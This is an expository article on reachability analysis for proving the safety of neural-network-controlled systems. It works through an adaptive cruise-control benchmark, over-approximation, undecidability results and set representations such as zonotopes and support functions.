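# Reachability analysis for verifying neural-network-controlled systems

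## The control loop and the safety question

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for computing all the states a dynamical system can enter, given its possible starting states and the outside influences that may act on it. It is mainly used to prove safety. If no computed state is dangerous, no behaviour of the modelled system is dangerous. The safety question came from computer science, where engineers ask whether any sequence of inputs can drive a program or a chip into a forbidden state. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) explains how to ask it of systems that obey differential equations, such as cars and aircraft. More recently, researchers have applied the method to systems controlled by neural networks, and since 2019 a yearly competition has compared the programs that do this.

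### Plant, controller and clock

The plant is the physical thing being controlled, such as a car, a drone or a motor. The controller observes the plant's state and computes the control input. When the controller is a neural network, the two together form a neural-network-controlled system. They form a loop because each control input changes the state from which the controller computes the next one.

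Engineers usually model the plant with a differential equation,

x′ = f(x, u, w).

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and x′ is its rate of change. The control input is u, and w is the disturbance, an outside input that the controller does not set.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed but slows it behind a slower vehicle, is a convenient everyday case. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the latest report on the yearly competition, give a small version with every number filled in. It has two cars, each with a position p, a speed v and an acceleration a, so the state is a list of six numbers. In metres and seconds, each car obeys

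p′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where c is the acceleration that the driver or the controller commands. The third equation makes the real acceleration lag behind the command, closing most of the difference in about half a second, and its last term is air drag. For the following car, c is the control input u. For the lead car the benchmark sets c to −2, so that it brakes steadily from the start.

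A digital controller does not act continuously. Once per control period it takes a reading and computes a command, and the actuator holds that command until the next reading. Engineers call this sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold. Course slides from École Polytechnique accordingly treat the loop as a "time-triggered" system. With a control period δ and a network κ, the input is

u(t) = κ(x(kδ)) for kδ ≤ t < (k+1)δ, where k = 0, 1, 2, …

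The cruise controller's period is 0.1 seconds, so at 30 metres per second the car travels three metres between readings. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the motion recursively. Each step takes the state at the latest reading, computes the command, and solves the plant's equation for one period with that command held constant. The state at the end of the period is the starting point for the next step. Because the command is held constant, the plant's state in the middle of a period is not enough to determine what happens next. Two cars with identical positions, speeds and accelerations may be carrying out different commands from their last readings.

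The loop usually also includes some ordinary arithmetic between the plant and the network. The cruise-control network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, rather than the six state variables. Wang and colleagues put such conversions in separate modules of the formal model, before and after the network, and a proof about the loop has to cover them too.

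Some analysts replace the differential equation with a difference equation, which describes the system only at discrete time steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines its systems this way. Such a model leaves out whatever happens between steps. For example, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) check for aircraft collisions only once a second, though they point to known techniques that would extend the check to the time in between.

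### What the network computes

The controllers in this literature are mostly feedforward networks: numbers enter at one end, pass through a fixed series of layers and leave at the other. Such a network has no memory of earlier readings, so the same input always produces the same command. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, writes each layer as two operations. The first multiplies the incoming vector y by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b,

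z = Wy + b,

and the second applies an activation function σ to each entry of z separately. The final layer usually omits σ. Seen from a single neuron, this amounts to a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, plus a constant, bent by σ. The bend is essential. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into one matrix multiplication and one addition.

Three activation functions recur. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same S-shape but runs from −1 to 1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases, while the graphs of sigmoid and tanh networks are curved.

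Controllers of this kind are small. The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons. If all five are hidden layers, followed by a single output neuron, the network has 1,821 weights and biases. Even so, nobody can tell by reading them how hard the car will brake at a given distance.

### Why engineers use networks as controllers

One reason to use neural networks as controllers is that they need less storage. The designers of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft calculated the best manoeuvre for a very large number of situations in advance and stored the results in tables, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that these tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, while the 45 networks that approximate them take up about 3 megabytes. Julian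 and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built a similar system whose networks gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. Because the two sometimes differ, evidence that the table is safe does not automatically apply to the networks.

In other cases the network imitates a slower controller. Sasaki and colleagues include a small vehicle whose network learned from model predictive control, a method that solves an optimisation problem over the coming seconds for each command. The trained network computes a command with only a few matrix multiplications.

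Reinforcement learning can train a network without a table or a teacher to copy. A training program lets the network act, usually in simulation, and adjusts its weights so that actions that earned a higher reward become more likely. This suits tasks for which nobody knows how to write a good control law. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) credit deep learning with much of the recent progress in robotics, from manipulating objects to general-purpose robots. They also explain that this progress makes assurance harder, because a learned controller can exploit gaps in its reward function, perform badly in situations unlike its training, and respond wildly to small adversarial changes in its input. A controller that earns a high average reward can still have any of these problems.

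### The safety question in symbols

The initial set X₀ contains every state from which the system may start. A single starting state would be of little use, because sensors are imprecise and no two encounters are identical. In the cruise-control benchmark, the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres along the road at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and the lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, both with zero acceleration. These speed ranges are narrow. Bak and Tran use a far larger initial set for their two aircraft, containing all states in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is the edge of the system's operating range.

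The unsafe set U contains the states that the system must never enter. The benchmark requires a gap of 10 metres plus the distance that the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, so U consists of the states in which

p_lead − p_ego < 10 + 1.4·v_ego,

where "ego" marks the following car. At 30 metres per second the required gap is 52 metres. A state can thus be unsafe long before the bumpers touch, and the same gap can be safe at one speed and unsafe at another. *Closing the Loop* also allows the unsafe set to change from step to step, which suits a moving obstacle.

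The analyst specifies a bounded set V and requires the disturbance w(t) to lie in V at every moment. Maler stresses that this description is set-theoretic and attaches no probabilities to the members of V. A gust that occurs once a century counts as much as a daily one if both lie in V, and events outside V are not considered. The cruise-control benchmark has no disturbance because it prescribes the lead car's braking. One could add a disturbance by letting the lead car's command be any w(t) between −2 and 0. The lead driver could then coast or brake in any pattern, so a single starting state would have infinitely many possible futures.

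The horizon T is the length of time that the analysis covers, here 5 seconds or 50 control periods. If the system starts in the benchmark's worst state and the following car keeps its speed regardless of the lead car, the equations above give a gap of about 67 metres after 5 seconds, well above what the rule requires. The car breaks the rule roughly 1.6 seconds later. A proof over 5 seconds is correct, but a controller in this benchmark could meet the rule for that long without reacting to the lead car.

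A trajectory is one complete history of the loop. Write ξ(t; x₀, w) for the state at time t when the system starts from x₀ under the disturbance signal w. If f is reasonably well behaved (locally Lipschitz continuous, which bounds how abruptly it can change), each starting state and each disturbance signal yield exactly one trajectory, although there is usually no closed formula for it. The reachable set gathers all the states on all these trajectories. Adapted to the sampled loop, Maler's definition reads

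R = { ξ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and w(s) ∈ V for all s }.

The loop is safe up to the horizon exactly when

R ∩ U = ∅,

that is, when the reachable set and the unsafe set have no state in common. If they do share a state, then some admitted start and some admitted disturbance lead to a violation. For general nonlinear systems no algorithm can compute R exactly in every case, so most programs compute an over-approximation, a somewhat larger set that is guaranteed to contain R.

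### Why a property of the network alone is not enough

Verifying the network without the plant is much easier, and many tools can prove statements of the form "for every input in this range, the network's output lies in that range". This is an open-loop property, because it concerns one pass through the network. A closed-loop property concerns the plant's states while the network and plant act on each other. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran and Xiang (2020) make the same distinction between specifications for a network, which constrain its outputs, and specifications for a control system, which constrain the plant's states.

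Some open-loop properties follow from the controller's structure. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a swinging mass has to steady a cart. Its networks end in a tanh, and the result is multiplied by 11, so the command always stays between −11 and 11, whatever the network's weights are, but this bound does not show that the cart will settle.

Even a more informative property can fail to guarantee safety. In a simplified version of the cruise-control problem, the lead car drives at constant speed and the brakes act instantly. Suppose a proof shows that the network commands a deceleration between 2 and 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap is 50 metres or less and shrinking. A car with closing speed s and deceleration d uses up s²/(2d) metres of the gap before it matches the lead car's speed.

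If the car reaches the 50-metre mark with a closing speed of 12 metres per second, it uses up 36 metres at the weakest permitted braking, plus at most 1.2 metres before the next reading, which leaves nearly 13 metres. If it arrives with a closing speed of 20 metres per second, even the strongest permitted braking needs about 67 metres, and the cars collide. Both cases use the same network, and its proved property holds in both, so the difference in outcome comes from the initial set.

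On a wet road, suppose the closing speed is again 12 and the brakes deliver half of what the network commands. The car then needs 72 metres if the commands stay at the weak end of the range and 48 if they stay at the strong end. Whether it hits the lead car depends on which commands the network issues along the way, and a bound on the output does not determine those. The property also does not cover what happens after the gap stops shrinking, when the network could speed the car up again.

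This problem also arises outside toy examples. An early property for the aircraft networks required the system to command a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran object that such a property doesn't account for how the aircraft responds to the turn, or for the possibility that the system changes its advice a moment later. Julian and Kochenderfer call these input-output properties "only sanity checks".

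A flaw in the network can also be harmless in closed loop. Suppose the cruise-control network commands full acceleration when the gap is five metres. It fails any sensible open-loop check, but if no trajectory from X₀ brings the gap below 50 metres, the flaw cannot cause a collision within the horizon. To find out whether any trajectory does, one has to analyse the car and the network together.

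## Why computing reachable sets counts as exhaustive verification

Engineers usually study a car and its network together by simulation. They pick a starting state and a disturbance signal, numerically integrate the plant's equation with the controller in the loop, and inspect the trajectory. If the car keeps its distance, they know that combination is safe. The initial and disturbance sets allow uncountably many other combinations, so no finite number of simulations can check them all. Maler argues that reachability analysis has the effect of running all these simulations, because it advances every trajectory together, one time step at a time.

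### Advancing all trajectories together

Most of the cases come from the disturbance. Maler (2011) points out in *On Under-Determined Dynamical Systems* that a simulator needs the initial state only once but needs a value for the disturbance at every step. In the cruise-control problem, the initial state is six numbers. If the lead driver may choose a new acceleration every tenth of a second, a 5-second simulation needs 50 more. Even if the driver can only brake at −2 or coast at 0, there are 2⁵⁰ possible signals, about 10¹⁵. At a microsecond per simulation, trying them all from a single initial state would take about 36 years.

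These histories form a tree. Its root is the initial state, and each node has one branch for each value the disturbance can take next. Simulation searches the tree depth-first, following one path to its end before starting another. Reachability analysis searches it breadth-first, using all the states the loop may be in now to compute all the states it may be in one step later.

The fiftieth level of the tree has 2⁵⁰ nodes whatever the order of the search, but storing each level as a set of states reduces the work. Two histories that reach the same state have the same possible futures, so the program has to follow that state only once. A set with infinitely many members can also have a very short description.

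Take a system with one variable,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + wₖ,

which starts anywhere between 0 and 4 and has a disturbance between −1 and 1. Halving the interval [0, 4] gives [0, 2], and adding the disturbance gives [−1, 3]. The next two steps give [−1.5, 2.5] and [−1.75, 2.25]. A few additions have covered every start and every sequence of three disturbances. Each number in the last interval is the endpoint of some trajectory, and no trajectory ends outside it.

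This works because the image of a union is the union of the images. Let Post(P) be the set of all states that can follow a state in P after one step. Then

Post(P ∪ Q) = Post(P) ∪ Post(Q),

since a state belongs to either side exactly when it can follow a state in P or a state in Q. The same holds for unions of infinitely many sets. Applying Post to a whole set therefore gives the same result as applying it to each member separately and collecting the results, and one can repeat this for as many steps as one likes. Nothing in the argument requires the system to be linear.

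Maler expresses the comparison as a change in the order of two unions. In the notation used above for trajectories,

⋃ₜ ⋃_w {ξ(t; x₀, w)} = ⋃_w ⋃ₜ {ξ(t; x₀, w)}.

Both sides give the same set. The right-hand side collects the whole trajectory for each disturbance signal in turn, as a simulator does, while the left-hand side collects the states that all the signals produce at each moment.

The argument holds only if the "state" includes everything that determines the system's future. In a sampled loop, the program must therefore either advance by whole control periods or include the command held between samples in the state.

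The sets also don't record which trajectory passed through which state. Safety can be checked without this information, because it depends only on whether any trajectory reaches an unsafe state. The information is needed for a requirement such as "every warning is followed by braking", which concerns the order of events along a single trajectory. Its absence also makes debugging harder, because when a set overlaps the unsafe states, engineers don't get a trajectory that leads there. Maler thinks engineers would accept reachability analysis more readily if programs could extract such trajectories.

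### From finite automata to differential equations

The idea comes from the verification of programs and digital circuits, where the number of states is finite. Clarke and Lerda's *Model Checking* credits the basic technique to Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and, independently, to Queille and Sifakis in 1982. For a safety property, a model checker can start with the initial states and repeatedly add every state that some input can produce from a state already collected. It stops when a round adds nothing new, and the collection then contains every state that any input sequence, however long, can produce. A circuit with 20 on/off memory elements has 1,048,576 states, so the search takes at most that many rounds.

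*A Unified Approach for Studying Discrete and Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Maler, 1998) compares this procedure with its continuous counterpart. When an automaton's next input is unknown, its current state has several possible successors, and computer scientists call the automaton nondeterministic. Similarly, when the disturbance w in x′ = f(x, w) is unknown, the state x has several possible rates of change, one for each w in V. In both cases the analyst considers all the possibilities.

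A program can't list a continuum of states one by one, but it can compute with whole sets of states. "Symbolic" model checkers already did this for large circuits, storing a set of states as a Boolean formula and manipulating the formula to compute the next set. Reachability analysis does the same with geometric shapes, such as a polytope stored as a list of linear inequalities.

The computation is no longer guaranteed to stop. In the one-variable example, the lower endpoint moves from −1 to −1.5 to −1.75, approaching −2 without ever reaching it. Every round adds new states, so a program that runs until a round adds none will never stop. This is why most of Maler's tutorial fixes a time horizon in advance.

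In his 2014 tutorial, Maler traces set-based computation partly to interval analysis, which numerical analysts developed to bound their computing errors. He credits the HyTech program with an early use on systems that mix continuous motion with switching, though only for motion at constant rates. In verification, the earliest explicit combination of numerical integration with polyhedra that he knew of was Greenstreet's 1996 work, but he later learned that Soviet researchers had worked on similar methods since the early 1970s. Maler himself wrote a paper with Thao Dang on computing reachable states in 1998 and an unpublished manuscript, *Computing Reachable Sets: an Introduction*, in 2008. The exhaustive-simulation argument appears in full in the 2014 tutorial.

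### What an over-approximation proves

If S is an over-approximation of the reachable set R, the proof of safety takes two lines:

If the computed set S contains every reachable state (R ⊆ S) and no unsafe state (S ∩ U = ∅), then no reachable state is unsafe (R ∩ U = ∅), so the control loop is safe.

If S ∩ U ≠ ∅, the shared states may all lie outside R, so nothing follows.

Suppose the cruise-control car always keeps at least 8 metres more than the required gap. A program whose sets underestimate the smallest gap by up to 5 metres will prove the car safe. A program that underestimates it by 10 metres may raise a false alarm for the same car and network, because its set may overlap the unsafe states. An engineer can't tell from the overlap alone whether the controller or the approximation is at fault.

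A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. Even a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so the difficulty is to keep S small enough to be useful while still including every reachable state. Maler's tutorial treats arithmetic on real numbers as exact, but rounding can make a computed set miss reachable states, so a rigorous program has to enlarge its sets to cover its rounding errors.

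An under-approximation supports the opposite conclusion. If every state in a set P belongs to R, and P overlaps U, then the loop is unsafe. A single exactly computed trajectory is an under-approximation, so one simulation that enters U disproves safety, while even a million that avoid U don't prove it. An analyst who uses both kinds of set can get three answers: safe, unsafe or unknown. If the answer is unknown, the analyst usually computes more precisely, for instance by dividing the initial set into smaller parts and analysing each one.

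### Testing, falsification and statistical guarantees

*An introduction to hybrid automata, numerical simulation and reachability analysis*, a textbook chapter, describes simulation as highly scalable and widely used, but says that simulating all the representative behaviours of a system is difficult.

Frehse (2015), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems and Validation of Controllers*, compares 1,000 simulations of a helicopter with one reachability computation, whose result he equates with more than 2²⁸ corner cases. A box in 28 dimensions has 2²⁸ corners, about 268 million, so 1,000 simulations could test at most one corner in every 268,000. For a linear system, simulating every corner would be enough, because every point in the box is a weighted average of corners and linear motion preserves such averages. With a neural network in the loop, the worst starting state may lie inside the box,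 so simulating all 268 million corners without finding a violation would not prove the system safe.

Nearby cases can also behave quite differently. Another of Frehse's examples is an electronic circuit that oscillates when one resistance is 0.201 and settles to a constant voltage when it is 0.241. Someone who simulated only one of these values would be wrong to expect the same behavior at the other.

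Random testing can also miss sustained disturbances when the disturbance varies over time. Suppose a tester tosses a coin in each of the 50 control periods to decide whether the lead car brakes or coasts. In nearly all simulations, the car will brake about half the time. An engineer would worry most about steady braking, which has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of occurring in any one simulation. Even braking in 40 or more of the 50 periods has only about a 1.2% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 simulations.

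Random tests that find no violations can still support a statistical guarantee. If the probability of a violation were 0.3% or more, 1,000 independent simulations would all pass at most 5% of the time. A tester who sees 1,000 passes can therefore state with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.3%. This calculation works for any number of state variables and requires no knowledge of the network, which makes it attractive for systems too large for reachability analysis. However, the result depends on the probability distribution from which the tester drew the cases, and describing the disturbance as a set doesn't supply one. The guarantee also doesn't rule out rare violations. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the tester would need about three billion simulations without a violation.

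Falsification deliberately searches for a violation. A search program simulates the loop, measures how close the trajectory came to the unsafe set, and changes the starting state or the disturbance to bring the next trajectory closer. In the coin-tossing example, such a search could move towards steady braking within a few rounds. Lerda, Kapinski and colleagues, in *Model Checking In-The-Loop*, used a software model checker to choose simulations systematically. Maler describes a method by Dang that adapts techniques from robot motion planning to find inputs that spread trajectories across the reachable states.

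If falsification finds a violation, the engineer has a concrete trajectory to examine, subject only to the simulator's numerical error. If it finds nothing, the loop may be safe or the search may have missed a violation. Over-approximation can prove that the loop is safe, but a failure to prove safety doesn't show that the loop is unsafe. It makes sense to use both methods on the same loop, and Verimag, the Grenoble laboratory where Maler worked, describes its simulation research as complementary to its reachability research.

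Some methods prove safety from a finite number of simulations. In one that Maler attributes to Alexandre Donzé, the program picks a starting state and draws a ball around it large enough to cover the whole initial set. It simulates from that state and calculates how far neighbouring trajectories can drift from the simulated one, which gives a ball for every later step. If no ball touches the unsafe set, the system is safe. If the simulated trajectory enters the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. If a ball touches the unsafe set but the simulated trajectory doesn't, the program covers the initial set with smaller balls and tries again.

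This method uses simulations to do reachability analysis, and it is sound only if the bound on the drift is sound. It scales to many state variables but not to many uncertain ones. Halving a box's width along each of six uncertain dimensions produces 64 smaller boxes, and halving those again produces 4,096. Computing with sets directly avoids this subdivision but requires handling geometric objects in as many dimensions as the system has state variables.

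### What "exhaustive" covers

A completed proof covers every trajectory of the model that starts in X₀, under every disturbance in V, up to the horizon T. If T is only 5 seconds, even a car that does not respond to the lead car passes the cruise-control benchmark. The proof also depends on the model's equations, so any error in them carries over to the conclusion.

The disturbance set V can leave out a gust that occurs in reality, but it can also be too large, so that the analysis covers behaviour that can't happen. Maler points out that a signal restricted only to stay within V may jump between its extreme values at any frequency. The lead car could then switch between full braking and coasting thousands of times a second. No real car does this, but the extra trajectories can enlarge the reachable set until it overlaps the unsafe set. The resulting alarm is correct for the model as written,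 so computing the reachable set more accurately wouldn't remove it.

The remedy is to describe the disturbance more carefully. One could make the lead car's commanded acceleration a seventh state variable and let the disturbance control only how fast it changes, within some limit. This excludes the impossible signals but adds a dimension to every set the analysis handles. Maler mentions researchers who instead shrink the system by treating some state variables as disturbances, accepting a more pessimistic answer.

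### What no algorithm can decide

Over-approximation is needed because finding the exact answer is provably undecidable for many kinds of system. This means that no algorithm gives a correct yes or no for every instance of the problem, though particular instances may still be easy.

Reachability can be undecidable even when each piece of a system's motion is trivial. In *Reachability for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Maler (2009) recounts work with Eugene Asarin and Amir Pnueli on systems whose space is divided into finitely many regions, each with one fixed velocity. Every trajectory is a chain of straight segments, which a computer can follow without numerical error.

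An algorithm can decide whether a trajectory in the plane that starts at one point ever reaches another. The trajectory can't cross itself, so if it keeps returning to the same edge it must spiral inwards or outwards. If λ is its position on the edge at one crossing, its position at the next is Aλ + B, where A and B are constants. The algorithm can calculate the limit of these positions and check whether the trajectory reaches the target before the limit. In three dimensions, trajectories can pass over and under each other, so this argument fails. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli showed that a three-dimensional system of this kind can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm for reachability in three dimensions would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing proved impossible. By 2009 Maler thought this line of research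 had little use beyond producing papers, and he had turned to approximation.

*ReachNN* (2019) shows that reachability is undecidable for neural-network-controlled systems because they are at least as expressive as nonlinear continuous systems, for which the problem is already undecidable. That argument relies on the complexity of the plant, but *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that the problem is undecidable even for trivial plants and ReLU networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs.

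A counter machine makes it plausible that three numbers are enough state for a control loop to run any program. The machine is a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, and their state consists of three numbers, the current line number and the two counters. A ReLU network can test whether a counter c is zero, because max(0, 1 − c) is 1 when c = 0 and 0 for every larger whole number. With enough such neurons, the network can compute one step of the program. If the plant returns the network's output as its next input, the loop runs the program, and deciding whether the loop ever reaches the "halt" line means deciding whether the program halts.

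Schilling and Zimmermann also find a class of systems for which the problem is semi-decidable. In this class, automata that read infinite sequences of symbols describe the plant and the sets of states. An algorithm will eventually confirm that a target is reachable if it is, but may run forever if it isn't. For a safety question, this means the algorithm will find any violation but may never confirm that there are none, which would be the more useful result.

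The counter-machine argument needs an unlimited number of steps. Over a fixed number of steps with such a simple plant, the loop is equivalent to one deeper ReLU network with finitely many linear pieces. If the initial and unsafe sets are polytopes, a program could check every piece, though there may be far too many to check in practice. A nonlinear plant usually has no formula for its motion over even one control period, so it still requires approximation over a fixed horizon. Positive results exist for restricted cases, including one for sigmoid networks from the developers of the tool Verisig.

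Where the problem is undecidable, a sound program must sometimes answer "unknown" or fail to stop. One might still hope that more computing time would shrink an over-approximation towards the true reachable set. Pieter Collins showed in 2005 that over unlimited time this hope can fail too. Consider

x′ = x²(1 − x), starting from x = −1.

The state rises towards 0 but never reaches it, so it never enters the unsafe set x ≥ 1/2. With a constant error of 0.0001 added to the right-hand side, the state passes 0 and reaches 1/2 after about 300 time units. A smaller error only delays the crossing. A program that represents the equation only to finite precision, however fine, can't rule out the crossing, so its over-approximation has to extend beyond 0.

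Collins proved that an algorithm working from such finite-precision information can approximate the reachable set from the inside, but that its outer approximations can converge to the reachable set only if the reachable and chain-reachable sets are the same. The chain-reachable set contains the states that a system can reach if arbitrarily small jumps may interrupt its motion. In this example, the chain-reachable set runs from −1 to 1, while the true trajectory stays below 0.

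A fixed horizon removes this obstacle for well-behaved equations. If L is a Lipschitz constant of f, meaning that moving the state by some distance changes f by at most L times that distance, then an error of at most ε in f displaces the state by at most

(ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

after time T. A program can in principle make this as small as it likes by reducing ε. With L = 2 per second and T = 5 seconds, the factor multiplying ε is about 11,000. A stable loop usually does much better than this bound, but a program can benefit from that stability only if its sets follow the motion closely from step to step.

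## Maler's method for linear systems

Computed sets match the plant's motion most closely when the plant is linear, meaning that each rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and inputs. The two cars in the cruise-control benchmark would be linear without the air-drag term in their equations. A loop containing a neural network is not linear, but the programs that analyse such loops reuse most of the methods developed for linear systems. Maler presents these methods in stages, starting with an algorithm that does not specify how a program stores its sets.

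### The incremental algorithm

Let R_[0,t](X) be the set of all states that trajectories starting in X visit between times 0 and t. A trajectory that runs for t₁ seconds and then for another t₂ seconds visits the same states as one that runs for t₁ + t₂ seconds without a break, so

R_[0,t₁+t₂](X₀) = R_[0,t₂](R_[0,t₁](X₀)).

A program therefore needs only a procedure for one short time step of length r, which it applies over and over:

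1. Start with P = X₀ and Q = X₀.
2. Replace P with R_[0,r](P).
3. Add the new P to Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run T/r times.

At the end, Q is the reachable set up to the horizon T. For a horizon of 5 seconds and steps of 0.1 seconds, the computation takes 50 rounds. A program that only has to check safety can also stop as soon as P overlaps the unsafe set.

Without a horizon, the program, like a model checker, stops when a round produces no new states (P ⊆ Q). It may never stop, because every round can add new states, as happens with the earlier system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + wₖ started from [0, 4]. If the same system starts from [−2, 2], the program stops after the first round, because halving the interval and adding the disturbance gives [−2, 2] again.

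The test also takes a lot of computation. Even if every P is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), their union Q usually isn't, so programs store Q as a list of convex sets. To test whether P lies inside Q, the program removes from P whatever lies in the first set on the list, then the second, and so on, and checks whether anything is left.

### Storing sets

A program that implements the algorithm needs a set representation, which is the family of shapes it uses to store P and Q. Maler requires that every set in the family have a finite description, and that the program be able to decide in finitely many steps whether a point belongs to a set. The family should also be closed under the algorithm's operations, so that applying one to sets in the family gives another set in the family. In practice, a close over-approximation of the result is enough.

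A finite description is of little use by itself. For example, "all states that some trajectory from X₀ visits by time T" describes the reachable set in one line, but testing whether a point fits this description requires solving the reachability problem.

For linear systems the algorithm mainly uses four operations. The linear map MP = {Mx : x ∈ P} moves every state in P forward by one step. The Minkowski sum

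P ⊕ Q = {p + q : p ∈ P, q ∈ Q}

adds every possible disturbance to every possible state. The convex hull of two sets contains all weighted averages of their points and fills the space between them. Intersection compares a computed set with the unsafe set.

A box stores the lowest and highest value of each variable. A polytope is a bounded convex body with flat faces, and a program can store it either as a list of its vertices or as a list of inequalities a·x ≤ b, one for each face. Converting one list into the other can take exponential time. An ellipsoid is a stretched and rotated ball, stored as a centre and a matrix. A zonotope is the set of all points

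c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is its centre and the vectors gᵢ are its generators. Star sets, which are common in neural-network verification, also allow further constraints on the coefficients αᵢ.

A support function describes a convex set P by how far it extends in each direction ℓ:

ρ_P(ℓ) = the largest value of ℓ·x over all x in P.

The program stores a procedure for computing this number instead of a list of P's corners or faces. For a zonotope centred on the origin, the procedure adds up |gᵢ·ℓ| over the generators gᵢ. For a polytope, it solves a linear programming problem. The values in all directions together determine P. Computing them in only a finite number of directions gives a polytope that encloses P and touches it on every face.

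Althoff, Frehse and Girard compare these representations and several others in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021). Here is a simplified version of their comparison for three of the operations.

| Representation | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Result is usually not a box | Add the endpoints | Take the higher lower end and the lower upper end |
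| Polytope, by vertices | Multiply each vertex | Add every pair of vertices | Convert to inequalities first |
| Polytope, by inequalities | Easy if the matrix is invertible | Can take exponential time | Join the two lists |
| Ellipsoid | Exact | Result is usually not an ellipsoid | Result is usually not an ellipsoid |
| Zonotope | Multiply the centre and each generator | Add the centres and join the generator lists | Result is usually not a zonotope |
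| Support function | Evaluate ρ_P at Mᵀℓ | Add the two values | No closed formula |

These representations also differ widely in how much storage they need. A box in 100 dimensions takes 200 numbers to store as lower and upper bounds, 10,100 as a zonotope, and 20,200 as a list of inequalities. A list of its vertices would contain 2¹⁰⁰ points, about 10³⁰, which no computer could hold.

Computing the reachable sets of a linear system with disturbances requires a linear map and a Minkowski sum at every step. Zonotopes and support functions handle both operations efficiently, which is why Althoff and colleagues single them out. However, they handle intersections poorly. For example, cutting one corner off a square leaves a shape without central symmetry, which cannot be a zonotope.

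### From a differential equation to time steps

The simplest linear system has no disturbance and moves in discrete steps, xₖ₊₁ = Mxₖ. A matrix maps a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images, so a program that stores P by its vertices can compute the next set by multiplying each vertex by M. The initial set of the cruise-control benchmark has 16 vertices because four of its six variables are uncertain. If a linear rule replaced the network and there were no drag, multiplying each vertex by a 6 × 6 matrix would take 36 multiplications, so 50 steps would take 16 × 36 × 50 = 28,800, plus a few additions for constants such as the set speed.

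For a differential equation x′ = Ax, the matrix exponential supplies M. The solution is x(t) = e^(At)x(0), where

e^(At) = I + At + (At)²/2! + (At)³/3! + …

and I is the identity matrix. Setting M = e^(Ar) gives the exact state after each step of length r. For the speed v and acceleration a of a car with no drag and a commanded acceleration of zero, the equations are v′ = a and a′ = −2a. A step of 0.1 seconds gives

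v_new = v + 0.0906a,  a_new = 0.8187a.

The set MP contains the states at the end of a step, but the plant also passes through states in between. For example, the position x₁ and velocity x₂ of a weight on a frictionless spring obey x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ in suitable units, so the point (x₁, x₂) moves around a circle at one radian per second. If the point starts at (1, 0) and a step lasts π/4 seconds, it covers an eighth of the circle. The convex hull of its first and last positions is a chord, but its path is an arc that extends up to 0.076 beyond the chord, so a program that kept only the chord could miss an unsafe state on the arc.

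Making the steps ten times shorter reduces the bulge to about 0.0008, and Maler notes that some early work with ellipsoids implicitly relied on the steps being short enough. Short steps make the error small but do not make the computed set an over-approximation. To guarantee that, the program has to bloat the set, which means enlarging it by at least the size of the error.

Le Guernic and Girard (2010), in *Reachability analysis of linear systems using support functions*, give an explicit margin. Without a disturbance, the program enlarges MX₀ by a ball of radius

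α = (e^(r‖A‖) − 1 − r‖A‖)·R

and takes the convex hull of the result with X₀. Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector, and R is the distance from the origin to the farthest point of X₀. The expression in brackets is what remains of the exponential series after its first two terms, which describe motion in a straight line. For the spring, α is 0.41 with the longer step and 0.003 with the shorter one. Both margins are several times larger than they need to be, but they shrink roughly with the square of the step length.

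If there is no disturbance, the program has to bloat only once. It computes an enclosure of all states visited during the first step, and repeatedly multiplying that enclosure by M gives enclosures for the later steps. Alternatively, Maler suggests treating the error as an additional input that may push the state by a small amount in any direction at every step. This also works for nonlinear systems and systems with disturbances.

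### Disturbances and the growth of the sets

With a disturbance, the system in discrete steps becomes

xₖ₊₁ = Mxₖ + dₖ, with dₖ in D,

where D contains every displacement that the disturbance can cause during one step. The sets then follow the rule

Pₖ₊₁ = MPₖ ⊕ D.

Le Guernic, Girard and Maler point out in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (2006) that D can also cover the errors made in simplifying the equations. The cars' drag term, 0.0001v², stays between 0.04 and 0.11 at speeds from 20 to 33 metres per second. An analyst could replace it with an unknown input in that range and treat the cars' equations as linear, provided the program also checks that the speeds stay within those limits.

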